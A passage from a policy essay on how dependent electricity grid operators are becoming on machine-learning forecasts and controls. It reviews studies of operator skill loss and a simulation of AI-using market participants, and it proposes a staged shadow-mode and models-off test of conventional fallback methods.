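Tighter margins are harder to reverse. Better forecasts let an operator hold less reserve, dynamic ratings let it send more power down existing lines, and faster studies let it connect more customers. Staff can restore an old reserve table in minutes, but they can't bring back a power plant that closed because it was no longer paid to stand by. Faster connection studies don't add to this problem if each new connection would also pass a conventional study. But if a line can serve a new factory only when a learned forecast sets the line's limit, the operator can't return to the conventional limit and still serve the factory.

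An auditor can measure this dependence by counting the hours each year when the grid needs its models to meet net load safely. In the earlier reserve example, the region's 56,000 megawatts of plants and batteries could safely meet a net load of about 52,000 megawatts with trained models but only 50,470 with fallback forecasts, which require more reserve. The auditor would count the hours when net load was between those two figures, and could do the same for line limits by rerunning the busiest hours with conventional ratings. If the count rises from year to year, the operator is losing its ability to run without the models.

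Finally, the number of controllable devices can grow beyond what people can manage. Stewart and colleagues report that Itron, which makes electricity meters, is adding processors that can run AI models to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices. If each gas plant can raise its output by 100 megawatts, staff need ten telephone calls to add 1,000 megawatts. With separately owned 5-megawatt batteries, they need 200 calls, which would take one person more than three hours at a minute per call. An auditor can easily track the number of calls needed to add 1,000 megawatts. That number stays low if small devices have stored schedules or if one company can instruct many of them without a trained model.

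Auditors may find that utilities keep poor records. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This is another reason to ask for a working forecast or a demonstration. New York's twice-yearly reports on utilities' use of AI would be a good place to publish the results.

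### What the experiments can tell us

There is little direct evidence on whether grid operators lose skills when they use learned tools. Stewart and colleagues present skill loss as a risk but do not measure it. In their comparison with an aircraft autopilot, they assume that the pilots can still fly by hand.

The closest experiment looked at how people use a learned assistant. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, studied a neural network that recommends how to fix the problems that contingency analysis finds. Operators normally solve these problems with written procedures and their own experience. The experiment measured:

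- the time from the appearance of a problem to the operator's solution;
- how much the operator changed on the grid, counting switching actions and changes in plant output;
- how far equipment was outside its limits, added up over the whole network;
- workload, using a standard questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index and a chest strap that recorded heartbeats, because the intervals between beats tend to vary less when people are working harder mentally.

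The experiment reported on one pilot participant, so it can't show whether the assistant helps operators in general. It also wasn't designed to test whether months of use would weaken their skills. A study of skill loss would have to test the same people without the tool twice, once before they started using it and again a year or more later. The measures Wenskovitch and colleagues chose would work well for both that study and a test of the fallback.

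Stewart and colleagues take their warning about misaligned decisions when only some operators have AI from a RAND study. They give no reference, but they probably mean *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that describes a computer simulation with no human participants. Its "operators" are companies that generate power or buy it for groups of customers, so we can learn little from it about control-room staff.

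In each round of the simulation, one company may change how much power it produces or takes. It picks an action $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{T\,u(a)}}{\sum_{a'\in A}e^{T\,u(a')}}$$

where $u(a)$ is the company's payoff and $T$ sets how strongly it favours the best option. The set $A$ contains every possible action for a company with AI, but only actions close to its current one for a company without. Each company usually chooses well and occasionally makes a mistake. Tapia and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times, for 1,000 rounds each, at several levels of AI use.

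The simulated system did best when companies with AI were a minority. With only a few, it reached the best overall result and mostly stayed there. As their number grew, it reached that result faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse one and did not recover. A company with AI could make a mistake so large that the next company often could not make up for it. Companies without AI acted as a buffer because they could make only small mistakes. Limiting every company to small changes made the system settle reliably, though at a worse result than with a few AI users. Giving companies with AI faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best option did not cause the same collapse.

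This differs from Stewart and colleagues' summary, since uneven use of AI was the best case in the simulation. The simulation therefore gives little support to the idea that neighbouring control rooms must all switch off their models together, although they should still tell each other when they switch them off. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that AI sometimes picks a very bad action from a long list. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and they describe their findings as suggestions for further research. A modest practical lesson is that limiting how far any one automatic decision can move the grid makes mistakes easier to correct, whether or not a trained model made the decision.

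### Whether people can still cope

Stewart and colleagues argue that doing without AI is not a safe default. They think grids are becoming too complex for people to reason about unaided, partly because data centres' demand is hard to predict. Manual work becomes a bottleneck in an emergency, tired staff misread complicated situations, and slow analysis makes them miss chances to act. A utility without AI may also be unable to coordinate large numbers of small devices.

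This argument rests on the authors' judgement and on general trends, without comparing control rooms that do and don't use AI. It is also partly about a choice that an AI halt would not force, because staff would still have solvers, state estimators and contingency analysis, which already do much of the reasoning that people can't do in their heads. The authors' own ratings also support caution. For autonomous grid control, they rate the consequences of a compromised or faulty AI system as the highest of all, but the consequences of not having one as only moderate.

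Others think that dependence is low because people make the decisions and conventional tools remain in place. ERCOT presents machine learning as a way to give operators recommendations so that they can decide faster. TenneT's switching tool in the Netherlands also only advises. This view is based on how control rooms work now, which is better evidence than a prediction. But many forecasts go straight into a solver without anyone approving them. Approving a plan is also a different skill from making one, so an operator who has routinely accepted good recommendations may struggle to make a plan without them.

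Approval can also become a formality that staff click through without reading. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, covers AI in the systems that run physical equipment. It lists model drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes among the risks that owners have to manage. Approving without reading would be one way of bypassing a safety process.

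Future tools may also work out a plan with the operator through repeated exchanges, and *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* takes a first step towards this. A person would still approve the plan, but would have done less of the work independently. The paper also gives the Idaho authors some support, because it describes narrower safety margins and a growing amount of information for operators to handle.

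On present evidence, people with conventional software can still run most grids, though at a higher cost and with less margin on the worst days. An operator could lose this ability within a few years if it stops maintaining the old models and uses up the grid's spare capacity. Because grids differ, each operator needs to test its own.

### A test in three stages

Stewart and colleagues recommend introducing an AI tool gradually. It first runs in "shadow mode" for some months, making recommendations that nobody acts on. Each recommendation then needs staff approval, and the tool acts alone only after it has proved reliable, for example by being right 99 per cent of the time. An operator can test its fallback in much the same way, by running the conventional method in shadow mode alongside the AI tool.

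The test starts with a one-day desk exercise. Staff receive the data that was available before a difficult past day, without any output from trained models, and must produce a forecast, a reserve requirement and a schedule by the usual deadline. As they work, the organiser adds problems, such as a supplier's wind forecast turning to zeros or a telephone number that no longer works. The exercise costs little and should find most of the expired licences, lost passwords and missing data.

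The fallback then runs in parallel for a season, preferably for one summer and one winter. Each day it produces a complete plan that the control room does not use. Engineers compare its forecasts with what happened and calculate how much reserve and redispatch it would have needed. They must make sure it doesn't take in a machine-learned weather forecast or any other output from the models it is meant to replace.

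To learn how hard the work is without the trained models, the operator needs a planned day with them off, because during parallel running they still run the grid. It should choose a mild day with plenty of spare capacity, warn its neighbours, buy the larger reserve in advance and remove the models one at a time, as in a real switchover. Staff should agree beforehand on the level of reserve at which they would turn the models back on. At the May 2026 prices used earlier, an extra 3,700 megawatts of reserve in Texas would cost about $400,000 for the day.

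| Measure | When to judge it | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | Season | Average error at most 1.6 times that of the trained model, with no lasting bias |
| Reserve used | Season | Errors exceed the fallback's reserve margin in no more than 1% of hours, and enough capacity was available to provide that margin in every hour |
| Redispatch cost | Season | No more than 10% above normal, and the solver always finds a plan within line limits |
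| Operator workload | Day with models off | Every schedule ready on time, no more missed checks than on a normal day, and no shift reporting a workload it could not sustain for a week |
| Equipment limits | Day with models off | No line or transformer over its limit for longer than the rules allow |

The forecast mark is close to what a simple regression achieved against the best trained models in the New England and PJM tests described earlier, while the other marks are judgements. An operator should set its own marks before the test starts so that nobody is tempted to relax them later.

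One successful day is weak evidence that forecasts and reserves are adequate. If errors in different hours were unrelated, a margin that was too small in 5 per cent of hours would still have a 29 per cent chance of lasting 24 hours without a failure. Over a 90-day season, it would fail in about 108 hours, compared with about 22 for a margin that met the 1 per cent target. A mild day also doesn't test the fallback in the conditions where it is weakest, so once staff have managed an easy day, the operator should repeat the test in windier or colder weather. Even a series of one-day tests would miss problems that build up slowly, such as postponed inspections.

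If the grid fails the parallel run because of missing data or untrained staff, the operator can usually fix the problem within months. If it fails because it has too little capacity, the operator must keep more plants available, slow new connections, or accept that halting machine learning would cause outages on the worst days. The operator should repeat the parallel run every year and after any large change to its software.

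Regulators could require these tests, but Stewart and colleagues note that there isn't yet a standard way to test even the AI tools for safe use on the grid. The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in supplying electricity, which may not cover an ordinary demand forecast. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

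It is unclear whether any grid operator has run a planned day with all its models off. Hydro-Québec's parallel models come close to the second stage for demand forecasts. Australia's wind and solar forecasting systems failed overnight in March 2025, which was an unplanned, partial version of the third stage.
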